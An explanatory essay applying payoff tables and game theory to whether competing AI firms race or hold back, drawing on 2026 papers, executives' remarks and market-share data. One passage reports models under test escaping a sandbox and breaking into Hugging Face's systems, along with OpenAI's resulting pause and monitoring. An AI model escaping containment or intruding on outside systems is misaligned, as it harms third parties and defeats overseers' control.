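# Restraint or racing: the payoffs of two competing AI firms

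## The choice two AI firms face

Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, and economists use it to study how fast competing companies develop AI. The simplest case has two firms with models of about equal quality. Each must choose between restraint, which means developing or releasing its next model more slowly so that safety work can keep up, and racing, which means developing or releasing it as fast as possible, with less safety work or testing.

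An AI firm can prefer that both it and its competitor go slowly, yet still race because it expects the competitor to race. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, answered "I think so" when asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, agreed, but added that it is "very hard to have an enforceable agreement" of that kind. In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this exchange and ask why two firms find it so hard to slow down when both would rather do so.

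### What restraint costs and what it buys

OpenAI's slowdown in August 2026 shows some of what a firm gives up when it chooses restraint. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two events as the background. In July, models that OpenAI was testing escaped from a sandbox (a closed test environment) and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI code. Early evidence also suggested that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the models it meant to release next. OpenAI also put its largest planned training run on hold with no end date. It began to run a monitoring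 system that adds about 20% to the computing needed for the work it covers, and said that it would not bill customers for this. Anthropic said that it did not need to slow down. It may simply have had less to fix, so this doesn't by itself show that it was racing, but OpenAI could not count on other firms to pause when it did.

Whether a 20% overhead is a lot depends on what else the firm could do with the chips. In September, Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI had stopped taking new subscribers for its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because it was short of computing power. Siddiqui attributes the shortage to heavy use of Astra, so monitoring may have contributed little. Still, a firm that short of computing power has no spare chips, and those it uses to monitor one model cannot serve paying customers or train the next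 model. If, for example, the monitored work took up half of a firm's computing power, the overhead would take up another tenth.

Longer delays reduce sales. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a developer that holds a release back for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, add some less obvious losses. A safer product may perform worse, as a self-driving car does under a speed limit, and a careful firm will not build some lucrative products. They expect firms to lose the most from restraint where there is a first-mover advantage, a lasting gain from being first, though they grant that in many markets the latecomer does better. Amodei claims in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or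 "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission. Amodei has an obvious interest in saying so, but these are the losses one would expect from the theory.

In return for restraint, the firm mainly gains time. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that safety progress takes time even if AI systems do most of the work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei writes that spending an extra year or two on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what their developers intend) before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. The same essay holds that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous ones. The value of a month of restraint therefore depends on what safety researchers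 can do with it.

A careful firm gets some of the benefit back as money. Askell and colleagues point out that customers pay more for products they know to be safe, and that a careful firm spends less on lawsuits and scandals. They also think these rewards are weaker in AI than in most industries, since few buyers can judge how safe a complex model is. But the firm that holds back bears the costs within weeks, while much of the safety benefits people who never paid for it, including the rival's shareholders.

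### The game in one table

A game in this sense has players, here Firm A and Firm B, who each have a set of choices. Every combination of choices gives each player a payoff, a number that measures how good the result is for that player. The numbers in the table are illustrative and could stand for billions of dollars of profit.

| | Firm B holds back | Firm B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A holds back** | A gets R = 6; B gets R = 6 | A gets S = 1; B gets T = 8 |
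| **Firm A races** | A gets T = 8; B gets S = 1 | A gets P = 3; B gets P = 3 |

A firm gets T when it alone races and S when it alone holds back. If both hold back, each gets R, and if both race, each gets P.

A best response is the choice that gives a firm the highest payoff, given what the other firm does. If Firm A expects Firm B to hold back, it would get 6 by holding back too and 8 by racing, so its best response is to race. If it expects Firm B to race, it would get 1 by holding back and 3 by racing, so its best response is still to race. Racing is therefore a dominant choice for Firm A, meaning that it gives Firm A a higher payoff whatever Firm B does. Because the table is symmetrical, racing is also dominant for Firm B.

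Firms talk most openly about the comparison between S and P, the two payoffs in the right-hand column of the table. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if its models' abilities far outstripped safety research. One executive's reason, reported in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, was that it made no sense to bind the company alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

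An equilibrium is a pair of choices from which neither firm gains by changing its own choice alone. The only equilibrium here is for both firms to race, since a firm that slowed down alone would drop from 3 to 1. Mutual restraint would give each firm 6, twice what it gets from mutual racing, but it is not an equilibrium because either firm could then get 8 by speeding up alone. Both firms can end up racing without being reckless or mistaken about the danger. Neither can end the race alone, which is presumably why Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, talked to staff in September 2026 about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival labs, as Siddiqui reported.

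These conclusions depend on the payoffs. If T were 5 instead of 8, a firm's best response to a rival's restraint would be restraint, and racing would no longer be dominant. Much of the disagreement about whether AI firms can slow down without losing too much is about how these four payoffs rank.

Each payoff also has to represent years of profit. A firm values future money less than money today, and its discount rate measures how much less. At a rate of 10% a year, $110 next year is worth $100 now. The discounted value of the firm's future profits is the sum of each year's profit after this adjustment.

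### What goes into a payoff

Askell and colleagues treat AI firms as if they cared only about profit. They do not find this plausible, and it is an odd description of companies whose founders and staff often talk about the fate of the world. They assume it because other motives will usually make a firm more careful and seldom less, so a profit-only firm is a kind of worst case. They also warn that people who treat companies as purely profit-driven may help to make them so.

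A firm that cares only about profit still cares about survival, since a ruined firm earns nothing. Modellers represent this risk in different ways. In the race game of *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), two companies choose between safe and unsafe development over several rounds. Each company then faces its own random draw, with odds that depend on how often it chose the unsafe option. A company that fails the draw loses everything it has earned, including the prize for winning. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study a disaster that ends both firms' profits, whichever firm caused it. Each firm in their model weights a future profit by the chance that no disaster has happened by then. Before discounting, a profit of 10 in a year that the industry has a 90% chance of reaching without a disaster counts as 9.

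A firm may also count the harm to everyone else, because a court makes it pay or because the people who run it care. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can release an AI system now or test it first, and assumes that a firm whose system causes a catastrophe bears only part of the damage, through liability. That assumption seems fair. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that companies have less reason to invest in safety where harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source, and a very large disaster could cost more than any company or insurer has.

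A firm's choice can depend on how much weight it gives to the harm it causes outsiders. In the table, racing always brings a firm 2 more than holding back (8 against 6, or 3 against 1). Suppose that each firm that races causes an expected harm of 4 to outsiders. A firm that counts a quarter of the harm it causes subtracts 1 from the gain and still races. A firm that counts three quarters subtracts 3, which makes restraint its dominant choice. The choice switches at one half, where the harm counted equals the gain from racing. Also counting the harm its rival causes would not change the firm's choice, because in this example that harm does not depend on what the firm does.

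Fudenberg and Koh say in a footnote that if firms took any social losses into account, they would find it easier to keep to a safe pace, and fewer conditions would lead both to always race.

A firm can choose well without bearing the whole harm, because it doesn't collect the whole benefit of its product either. Customers usually get more out of it than they pay. Choi and colleagues find that, for a firm without competitors, the private and social incentives agree when the firm bears the same share of the harm as it keeps of the benefit. But they also find that competition can lead to a premature release even when this condition holds, so rivalry is a problem in addition to the harm that firms ignore.

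### From patent races to AI races

Economists studied races between firms long before anyone applied the idea to AI. In a first group of models, which includes Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979), each firm decides only how much to invest in research, and the economist works out how the make-up of the industry affects the speed of invention. The race can also affect the make-up of the industry. *Patent Races and Market Structure* (Vickers, 1985) gives the example of a newcomer that can enter a market only if it beats the established firm to a patent. By the 1980s economists also had models in which firms watch each other's progress and respond to it. The firms in these races faced no shared danger, since the loser of a patent race lost money but the research itself put nobody else out of business.

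In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) added the danger in the first model of an AI race. Teams can skimp on precautions to finish first, and the winner's precautions determine the chance of disaster. The teams have no customers and face no competing products after the race ends. Askell and colleagues, all then at OpenAI, applied the problem to companies, which face buyers, courts and regulators. They also allowed that the race might never end, so that a firm must keep defending its lead. They argued that drug companies, which also gain from speed, don't compete by cutting safety because regulation and liability already make them pay for their failures. They also drew up a two-by-two table like the one above and listed five things that favour cooperation. Four are changes to the table's payoffs (a higher R, a higher S, a lower T and a lower P), and the fifth is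 trust that the other firm will hold back.

The formal two-firm models followed in 2026, when the choice became practical. Choi and colleagues published theirs in May. *Racing to Ruin*, from July, assumes that a firm that stops developing can never start again. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, from September, drops that restriction and lets each firm change its speed at any moment, anywhere from a full stop to a flat-out race. These theoretical papers establish what firms would do if the assumptions held, but not how well the assumptions fit OpenAI or Anthropic.

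### Why two firms, when there are more

The industry has more than two firms. Fudenberg and Koh recount that after Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026, the heads of at least three other American AI companies voiced support.

One reason to model only two firms is simplicity. With two choices each, two firms can produce four combinations, while five can produce thirty-two. It is also clear whose reaction matters, because a firm that slows down has only one rival to watch, and that rival knows it is being watched. Some results also apply to larger groups. Fudenberg and Koh show that two firms that see each other's moves immediately will stop by a certain level of risk. They argue that the reasoning extends to any number of firms, since each one that stops knows that the rest will see it and have the same reason to follow.

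Other results may not carry over so well. Two firms might agree on restraint and lose their customers to a third. Armstrong and colleagues found that extra teams usually make their race more dangerous, although the effect can reverse when each team knows only its own ability. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn modelled the role of market structure in a working paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026; see also UChicago Harris, 2026). They show that splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts those resources towards speed, so a two-firm model may well be too hopeful on this point.

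The table simplifies the firms as well as their number. Restraint comes in degrees, as Askell and colleagues concede about their own version, and a company can neglect safety without deciding to. Its rival may not be able to tell whether it is keeping its word. Real firms are also not always level. Anthropic's revised policy of February 2026 promises to delay a dangerous model only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead", as quoted in Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). A single table cannot represent a firm with that policy, because its best response changes once its rival catches up.

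## How the order of the payoffs decides the game

If a firm expects its rival to hold back, it compares R (joint restraint) with T (racing alone). If it expects its rival to race, it compares P (a joint race) with S (holding back alone). In each comparison, either payoff can be the larger one, so there are four kinds of game.

### Four games

| Game | Order of the payoffs | Best response to a rival that holds back | Best response to a rival that races | Equilibria |
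|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | Race | Race | Both race |
| Stag hunt | R > T and P > S | Hold back | Race | Both hold back, or both race |
| Chicken | T > R and S > P | Race | Hold back | One races, the other holds back |
| Harmony | R > T and S > P | Hold back | Hold back | Both hold back |

The mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the prisoner's dilemma in 1950 at RAND, an American research institute. In the dilemma, police question two suspects separately. Each suspect does better by betraying the other, whether or not the other stays silent, yet both do better if both stay silent than if both betray. Firms with payoffs of 8, 6, 3 and 1 face the same dilemma.

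In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but either can catch a rabbit alone. A hunter who goes after the stag while the other chases rabbits gets nothing, so each wants to do whatever the other does. In the usual version R is also larger than P, so both prefer the equilibrium in which they hunt the stag, and a hunter would chase rabbits only out of doubt that the other will join the hunt.

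Chicken takes its name from two drivers who speed towards each other, each hoping that the other will swerve. Each driver wants to do the opposite of what the other does. Two AI firms would be playing Chicken if a race between them were so dangerous that each would rather come second than race too. In Harmony, restraint is each firm's best choice whatever the other does, so there is no problem to solve.

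Deadlock (T > P > R > S) resembles a prisoner's dilemma in that racing is dominant, but the firms prefer a joint race to joint restraint. The laboratory game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) has this order, with payoffs of 2.4, 2, 1 and 0.6 per round. It becomes a dilemma only because unsafe choices also build up a risk of losing everything. Once that risk can exceed about 13%, two players who always choose the safe option do better than two who never do.

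### Two worked tables

The payoffs in the next two tables are illustrations. With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, the firms are in a prisoner's dilemma.

| | Firm B holds back | Firm B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A holds back** | A gets 3; B gets 3 | A gets 0; B gets 5 |
| **Firm A races** | A gets 5; B gets 0 | A gets 1; B gets 1 |

Racing is again the dominant choice. If the firms choose only once, Firm A does better by racing whatever it believes about Firm B. Suppose it thinks that Firm B will hold back with probability p. Its expected payoff is 5p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 4p from racing and 3p from holding back, so racing is ahead by 1 + p. With these numbers, the more Firm A trusts Firm B to hold back, the more it expects to gain by racing.

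With R = 4, T = 3, P = 2 and S = 0, the same firms are in a stag hunt.

| | Firm B holds back | Firm B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A holds back** | A gets 4; B gets 4 | A gets 0; B gets 3 |
| **Firm A races** | A gets 3; B gets 0 | A gets 2; B gets 2 |

Now the best choice depends on p. The expected payoff is 4p + 0(1 − p) = 4p from holding back and 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p from racing. Holding back is better when 4p > 2 + p, or p > 2/3. A firm that thinks its rival is 60% likely to hold back still races, because it expects 2.6 from racing and 2.4 from holding back.

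For any stag hunt, the same steps give the general rule that a firm holds back when

p > (P − S) / [(P − S) + (R − T)].

P − S is what a firm loses by holding back against a rival that races, and R − T is what it loses by racing against a rival that holds back. The formula does not include the gap between R and P. If R were 14 and T were 13, joint restraint would give each firm seven times the payoff of a joint race, but a firm would still need to be more than two-thirds sure that its rival would hold back before doing so itself. So two firms may still race even if they agree that slowing down together would be far better.

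### What the Davos remarks reveal

What Hassabis and Amodei said at Davos in January 2026 fits two of these games. Their remarks came from separate panels, as Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help* reported at the time, although Fudenberg and Koh treat them as one exchange in *Racing to Ruin*. On one panel, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Hassabis about a pause by every competitor. In his answer, which Wright (2026) quotes in full in *Which AI Titan should you root for?*, Hassabis said "I think so" and added that a pause by one company, or even by the West, was "no use unless the whole world agrees", at least on minimum standards.

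In the other panel, Amodei said "I wish we had five to 10 years" before AI outdoes humans at everything, instead of one or two. This is the best-known line, but its meaning changes when read in context in the World Economic Forum transcript. Amodei's reason for not slowing down was that "geopolitical adversaries" were building the same technology, and Amodei thought an enforceable agreement with them would be very hard to reach. Amodei said that if America stopped selling them chips, the remaining competition would be between Amodei and Hassabis, which Amodei was "very confident that we can work out".

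Both executives, then, prefer joint restraint to a joint race, so R is larger than P. Transformer called their position a prisoner's dilemma because each would like to slow down but neither will do it alone. But refusing to slow down alone shows only that P is larger than S, which is also true in a stag hunt. To tell the two games apart, we need to know whether T is larger than R, that is, whether DeepMind would carry on if it knew that everyone else had stopped. Nobody on stage asked about this.

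Fudenberg and Koh take the remarks to suggest that each firm would slow down if its rivals did, which would make R larger than T. They may be right, but a firm in a prisoner's dilemma would also advocate a pause for everyone and then be tempted to break it. Wright calls the answer "a pretty easy thing to say", since nobody expects all the other companies to agree soon. Amodei's confidence about working things out with Hassabis is perhaps weak evidence for a stag hunt between their firms. The worry about enforcement points to a prisoner's dilemma with China, because an agreement needs enforcing only if someone would gain by breaking it. OpenAI's partial pause in August 2026 doesn't show which game the firms are playing, since Anthropic may have had no need to join it.

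### The argument that it is a prisoner's dilemma

People who think that T exceeds R mostly write about countries, though their reasoning carries over to firms. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out the view they mean to attack as four assumptions:

1. Developers can soon build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every cognitive task.
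2. Whoever controls AGI while rivals do not can use it to dominate them.
3. A country's security and prosperity depend on who gains that power.
4. Some other country is already racing to AGI, or is likely to.

If AGI brings domination, then racing alone has an enormous payoff and holding back alone is disastrous. The two philosophers represent this with T = 4, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 0. Supporters of racing add that safety researchers need to study the most capable models, and may also need those models to help with the research. If so, a slowdown would also slow safety work, and joint restraint would be worth less than it seems.

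The essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes two writers who argue that restraint can't last. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that a country months behind on AGI could be "permanently left behind", so any arms control agreement would be "extremely unstable". Hunter Ash argued in 2026 that a country can build nuclear weapons without firing them, and the threat to fire back deters attacks. With AGI, in Ash's view, building and firing "are the same action", so a country that has held back has nothing to retaliate with. Ash thinks restraint could work only if the chance of doom were "well north of 50%".

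Much of this concerns S, the payoff to a firm that holds back alone, and S is just as bad in a stag hunt. The assumption that somebody else is racing would be unnecessary in a prisoner's dilemma, where racing is the better choice whatever the other firm does. Anyone who sees no urgent need to race against a rival that holds back has partly conceded that T, the payoff for racing alone, is no higher than R, the payoff when both hold back.

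Models of firms better support the label "prisoner's dilemma". In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that above a critical market size, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. A firm can thus consider the race a bad bet and still be unable to leave it. Strategists also still use the label. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) starts from a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China.

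### The argument that it is a stag hunt

The main reply is that a developer can cause a disaster without any help from its rival, so the danger lowers T as well as P. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* works this out for superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. If neither side builds it, both get 0. If one side builds it and keeps control, that side gains W and the other loses W. With probability q the winner loses control, and both sides suffer a loss of D. Racing alone then pays (1 − q)W − qD on average, which is better than 0 only if

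q < W / (W + D).

The game is a prisoner's dilemma below that level of risk and a stag hunt above it. If a disaster is as bad as victory is good, the boundary is 50%, close to Ash's figure. If a disaster is nine times as bad, the boundary is 10%, and Amodei and Elon Musk have both given probabilities of 10% or more. How much a side would lose by coming second doesn't affect the boundary, though a larger loss means each side needs more trust before it holds back.

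The result depends heavily on who is choosing. A head of state, or a founder thinking about their family, may consider everyone's death far worse than any victory is good. A firm that cares only about profit can lose no more than it is worth. For example, suppose a firm worth $1 trillion would gain $3 trillion by winning. Its boundary is 3/(3 + 1), or 75%, so it would race alone even at a 70% risk of ruin. "Prisoner's dilemma" may therefore describe an AI company's situation better than that of the people who run it.

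Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a similar conclusion by changing their table in two steps. They first lower P from 2 to 1, because a joint race leaves researchers less time to make each generation of models safe and adds other dangers, such as a war to stop the leader. Racing is still dominant. They then lower T from 4 to 3, because a lead may not bring domination if rivals can steal the leader's model or sabotage its data centres. T then equals R, so racing is no longer strictly better against a rival that holds back. This result is fragile, because the belief formula now gives a threshold of 1/(1 + 0), or 100%, and a country with any doubt about its rival would still race. Their case would be stronger if they had also subtracted the danger from T, since a country that races alone runs much of the same risk.

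Others reach the stag hunt more directly. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that the race to superintelligence is so dangerous that both countries would rather stop. They call it a "trust dilemma", which has the same two equilibria as the stag hunt. *The Selfish Moratorium*, from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, makes the more modest claim that a moratorium serves a state's own interest under certain conditions, and leaves open whether those conditions hold today. Fudenberg and Koh find the same division for firms that care only about profit. When the risk is low relative to the profit from further development, each firm carries on whatever its rival does. When the risk is high, a firm wants to stop if and only if its rival stops, and "the problem is coordination, not competition". Their later model compares racing with pacing. Of the two, only racing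 is an equilibrium when risk is low, both are when it is moderate, and only pacing is when it is high.

Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, responds to the objection that the companies are visibly racing and say so themselves, maintaining that going fast is "not clearly good, even selfishly". The formal games support this, since both the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt have an equilibrium in which both firms race. An observer therefore can't tell which game the firms are in just by seeing them race.

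### RAND's model: one formula, two games

The RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) shows how the same model can produce either game. In the model, two countries compete to develop AGI, and exactly one will succeed. Each chooses between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. The winner receives F, and the other country receives a smaller amount, L. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the slower country wins with probability x, which is below one half. Both countries lose c if either accelerates, because AGI developed in haste endangers everyone.

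In the terms used here, with acceleration as racing, the expected payoffs are:

- R = 0.5F + 0.5L
- T = (1 − x)F + xL − c
- P = 0.5F + 0.5L − c
- S = xF + (1 − x)L − c

T − R equals (0.5 − x)(F − L) − c. The product (0.5 − x)(F − L), or G, is the expected gain from being the only firm to race, before counting the danger. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if G is larger than c, and a stag hunt, which the RAND authors call a coordination game, if G is smaller.

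Suppose F is 10, L is 2 and x is one quarter, so that G is 2. With a shared cost c of 1, the payoffs are T = 7, R = 6, P = 5 and S = 3, which is a prisoner's dilemma. With a shared cost of 3, they are R = 6, T = 5, P = 3 and S = 1, which is a stag hunt. The belief threshold in this model is G/c, so a country facing a cost of 3 must be more than 2/3 sure that its rival will show restraint, while one facing a cost of 20 need only be more than 10% sure. A larger first-mover advantage has the opposite effect to a larger shared cost, and can turn the stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma.

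Chicken and Harmony both need S to be larger than P. In this model P exceeds S by exactly G, so neither game can arise while racing improves a country's chances and coming first is worth more than coming second. If only one of those conditions were reversed, and haste still did harm, restraint would be dominant. Chicken would require a negative c, meaning that hasty development did good. Abraham and colleagues also list a route to Chicken in which the slower country is more likely to win and second place is worth more than first, but these two reversals cancel out in their formula. They consider the conditions for Chicken unrealistic.

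That verdict assumes that one racer creates all the danger and a second adds none. The RAND paper lists this as a limitation. If the prizes stay the same but the danger lowers each side's payoff by 1 with one racer and by 4 with two, the payoffs become T = 7, R = 6, S = 3 and P = 2, which is chicken. If the reductions are 3 and 6, then R = 6, T = 5, S = 1 and P = 0, and restraint is dominant. Two careless firms could plausibly be more dangerous than one, since each can make its own mistake. In *Racing to Ruin*, by contrast, only the leader's technology determines the danger, so a trailing firm adds none. Hassabis's remark that a lone pause is no use fits that model better.

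The model also assumes that both firms agree about the danger. If one firm puts the shared cost at 1 and the other puts it at 3, the less worried firm races whatever the other does. The more worried firm would hold back if it could trust the other to do the same, but it can't, so it races too.

### Five factors that make restraint easier

Askell and colleagues did not commit to one of these games. Their five factors apply to several of them, with trust as the probability p. The table shows how each factor changes the two worked examples. The relevant payoff changes by 3 in the prisoner's dilemma (R = 3, T = 5, P = 1, S = 0) and by 1 in the stag hunt (R = 4, T = 3, P = 2, S = 0).

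| Factor | What changes | Effect in the prisoner's dilemma | Effect in the stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| High trust | p rises | None: racing still pays more | The firm holds back once p passes 2/3 |
| Shared upside: more to gain from joint restraint | R rises | Becomes a stag hunt | Threshold falls to 1/2 |
| Low exposure: less harm from holding back alone | S rises | Becomes chicken | Threshold falls to 1/2 |
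| Low advantage: less to gain from racing alone | T falls | Becomes a stag hunt | Threshold falls to 1/2 |
| Shared downside: more to lose from a joint race | P falls | Becomes chicken | Threshold falls to 1/2 |

In the stag hunt, every factor helps bring about joint restraint. In the prisoner's dilemma, only a higher R or a lower T can make joint restraint an equilibrium of a single round, because only these affect a firm's choice when its rival holds back. Warnings about how badly a joint race would end lower P, but on their own they may persuade one firm to give way while the other keeps racing. Warnings that a lone racer could also ruin itself do more good because they lower T. Askell and colleagues make the general point in a footnote that any change that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt, but not the other way round. They also note that trust can backfire in games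 like chicken, where a firm that is sure of its rival's restraint does better by racing.

Trust and payoffs also affect each other. If joint restraint becomes more profitable for Firm B, Firm A has more reason to expect restraint from it, and Firm B can see this. Distrust can spread in the same way. Firms act on their estimates of the payoffs, so a firm that wrongly believes its rival would benefit from a race can end up in one that neither wanted. Evidence about the rival's actual interests may be enough to prevent this, without any change to the payoffs themselves.

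## What being first is worth: users, talent and lock-in

In RAND's model, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma when the payoff for coming first is much larger than the payoff for coming second. For two AI companies, that difference depends on what customers, developers and researchers do once both have a product. If they all move to whichever model is best, a firm that launches six months late loses roughly six months of sales, but if most of them stay with the company they started with, the late firm may never win them over.

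### Being first, being better and being big

A first-mover advantage is the lasting gain a firm gets from being first rather than second with the same product. Suppose Firm A launches a model six months before Firm B launches an equally good one. Firm A earns $2 billion in those six months, while it has the market to itself. After Firm B enters, Firm A earns $3 billion a year and Firm B earns $2 billion a year. The first-mover advantage is the extra $1 billion a year that Firm A continues to earn. The profit from the first six months does not count because it ends when Firm B enters.

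If the firms had launched together and shared the market equally, each would have made $2.5 billion a year. The advantage therefore adds $0.5 billion a year to T, the payoff for racing alone, and takes the same amount from S, the payoff for holding back alone. It leaves R and P unchanged, because two firms that choose the same speed have equal chances of being first.

A firm with a better model also outsells its rival, whether or not it was first. Economies of scale favour the biggest firm, which may not be the first. Training a model costs the same however many people use it. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, cite an estimate that the computing power to train Google's Gemini Ultra cost $130 million in 2023. That is $13 per user with 10 million users and $1.30 with 100 million. Google launched its chatbot after OpenAI did, but it could reach that scale quickly because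 so many people already used its other products.

Coming second also has advantages. The follower can see which products sell and which safety problems turn up, and it can train a smaller model to imitate the leader's, a technique called distillation. A lead can also lose its value quickly. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues found in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (2025) that the price of using a model as good as GPT-4, OpenAI's best in 2023, fell by a factor of about 1,000 in two years. But cheaper models don't win every customer. Open models, which anyone can download and run, cost about 90% less than closed models with similar test scores, yet in December 2025 they had only a quarter of the usage on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models.

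### User data

A firm with many users learns more about what people ask for and where its model fails. It can train the next version on their prompts, corrections and ratings, and the better model then attracts more users. Choi and colleagues cite the Portuguese competition authority, which stresses that unusual requests are valuable because they are hard for a developer to anticipate.

In *Data-enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage* (2023), the economists Hagiu and Wright modelled competition between firms that learn from their customers. They distinguish learning across users, where one person's data improve the product for everyone, from learning within a user, where the data improve it only for that person. They explain in Oxera's *Data-enabled learning* (2021) that gaining customers improves the product for each of them only when the firm learns across users, and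 complain that people who treat all learning from data as a network effect make "exaggerated claims of competitive advantage and lock-in".

In their model, whether a lead in quality lasts depends largely on the shape of the learning curve. Suppose that ten times as much user data halves a model's distance from a perfect score of 100, and that the leader always has ten times as much data as its rival. When the rival scores 60, the leader scores 80. Once each has ten times more data, they score 80 and 90, and after another tenfold increase they score 90 and 95. The leader still has ten times the data, but its lead has shrunk from 20 points to 5. If each tenfold increase instead added 10 points without limit, the lead would stay at 10 points. Customers' beliefs also matter, because people who expect the leader to improve fastest will join it and supply the data.

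The history of the chatbot market suggests that user data brings diminishing returns. Korinek and Vipra report that at the end of 2023 OpenAI's models accounted for 69% of spending on generative AI, counting the Microsoft products built on them, and Google's for 7%. OpenAI should have pulled away if user data were decisive, but by November 2024, 16 developers had models that beat the original GPT-4 in a public ranking based on users' votes. One was Elon Musk's xAI, which reached the top three within 17 months of its founding, though it could train on posts from Musk's social network, X. Korinek and Vipra worry about concentration in AI, yet they too say that user data is "not the main source of quality gains". ICLE, an American think tank, calls the empirical evidence for data network effects scant.

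So data feedback probably adds little to T and takes little from S. Most of what it adds disappears once the rival's model is as good, although a leader with more users might pull ahead again.

### Memory, settings and routines

An assistant that remembers a user's projects and preferences works better for them than one that starts from nothing, which gives them a reason to stay. They may also have saved prompts, connected their email and calendar, and built a working routine around it. Lock-in means that users or developers stay with a product because leaving is difficult or expensive, even if a rival's is better.

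For example, suppose a user values the time it takes to switch assistants at $60, and the other assistant is worth $5 a month more to them. Switching would take a year to break even, so a user who expects their current provider to catch up within six months will stay. Rapid progress can therefore make customers less willing to switch, although some will use both assistants.

Lock-in raises T and lowers S because customers who can't easily leave the first firm are hard for the second to win. It can also last after the first firm loses its technical lead, whereas the advantage from data feedback mostly can't.

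Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, estimate how much it helps to know the user. They inferred people's tastes from about 115,000 votes on Arena, a website where visitors compare anonymous answers from two models, and then simulated a system that picks the best of ten models' answers. The system beats the best single model 54% of the time if it knows only the question and 65% if it also knows the user's tastes, so most of the gain comes from knowing the user.

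But that knowledge is easy to move. When the researchers described a user's tastes in the instructions to a single model, they estimated that its answers beat its ordinary ones 68% of the time on a sample of 100 questions. In another simulation, a system that began with no knowledge of the user closed 58% of the gap after 40 comparisons. A user could therefore take much of the benefit to a rival in a paragraph of text. However, these are tastes in things like length, layout and accuracy. An assistant that remembers two years of a user's work may be much harder to leave, unless the firm lets the user export that memory.

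### Apps and developers

Developers usually reach a model through an API, a connection that lets their software send it requests. A company that builds on one provider's API writes and tests its prompts for that provider's models, and has to test everything again if it switches providers. This extra work raises T and lowers S, as a user's saved settings do, and switching still requires it after the rival has caught up.

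A platform has a stronger hold, because users come for the apps and developers come for the users. Neither group wants to leave before the other does. Korinek and Vipra saw custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that outsiders adapt for particular uses, as a possible first step toward a platform. People made more than 100,000 of them in about a year. But most of the value of an AI model doesn't depend on who else uses it, so Korinek and Vipra expect network effects to be much smaller than they were for social networks or online marketplaces.

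Businesses such as OpenRouter also make switching easier. OpenRouter gives developers access to hundreds of models through a single API and charges a 5.5% fee on the credits they buy. Developers still have to test the models they switch to.

### What consumers do

ChatGPT was the first of today's big assistants and is still the largest. Sensor Tower, which tracks app and website use, put ChatGPT's share of users at 65.3% in December 2024 and 52.8% a year later (Digital Applied, 2026). The share was 46.4% at the end of May 2026, according to Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* (2026). The first two rows of the table come from the same article, and the third from Sensor Tower's own summary, Huang (2026), *State of AI 2026*.

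| Sensor Tower's figures, 2026 | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of users | 46.4% | 27.7% | 10.3% |
| Monthly users | 1.1 billion | 662 million | 245 million |
| Minutes per user per month | 215 | 100 | 120 |
| Share of the three assistants' combined time | 71% | 20% | 9% |

The last row is approximate because it multiplies users by minutes. ChatGPT's share depends heavily on the measure, since it has fewer than half of the users but far more than half of the use. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) reports Graphite's estimate for September 2026, which is higher still because it counts sessions across six chatbots. It seems that many people have tried a rival, while most of the activity has stayed with the first mover.

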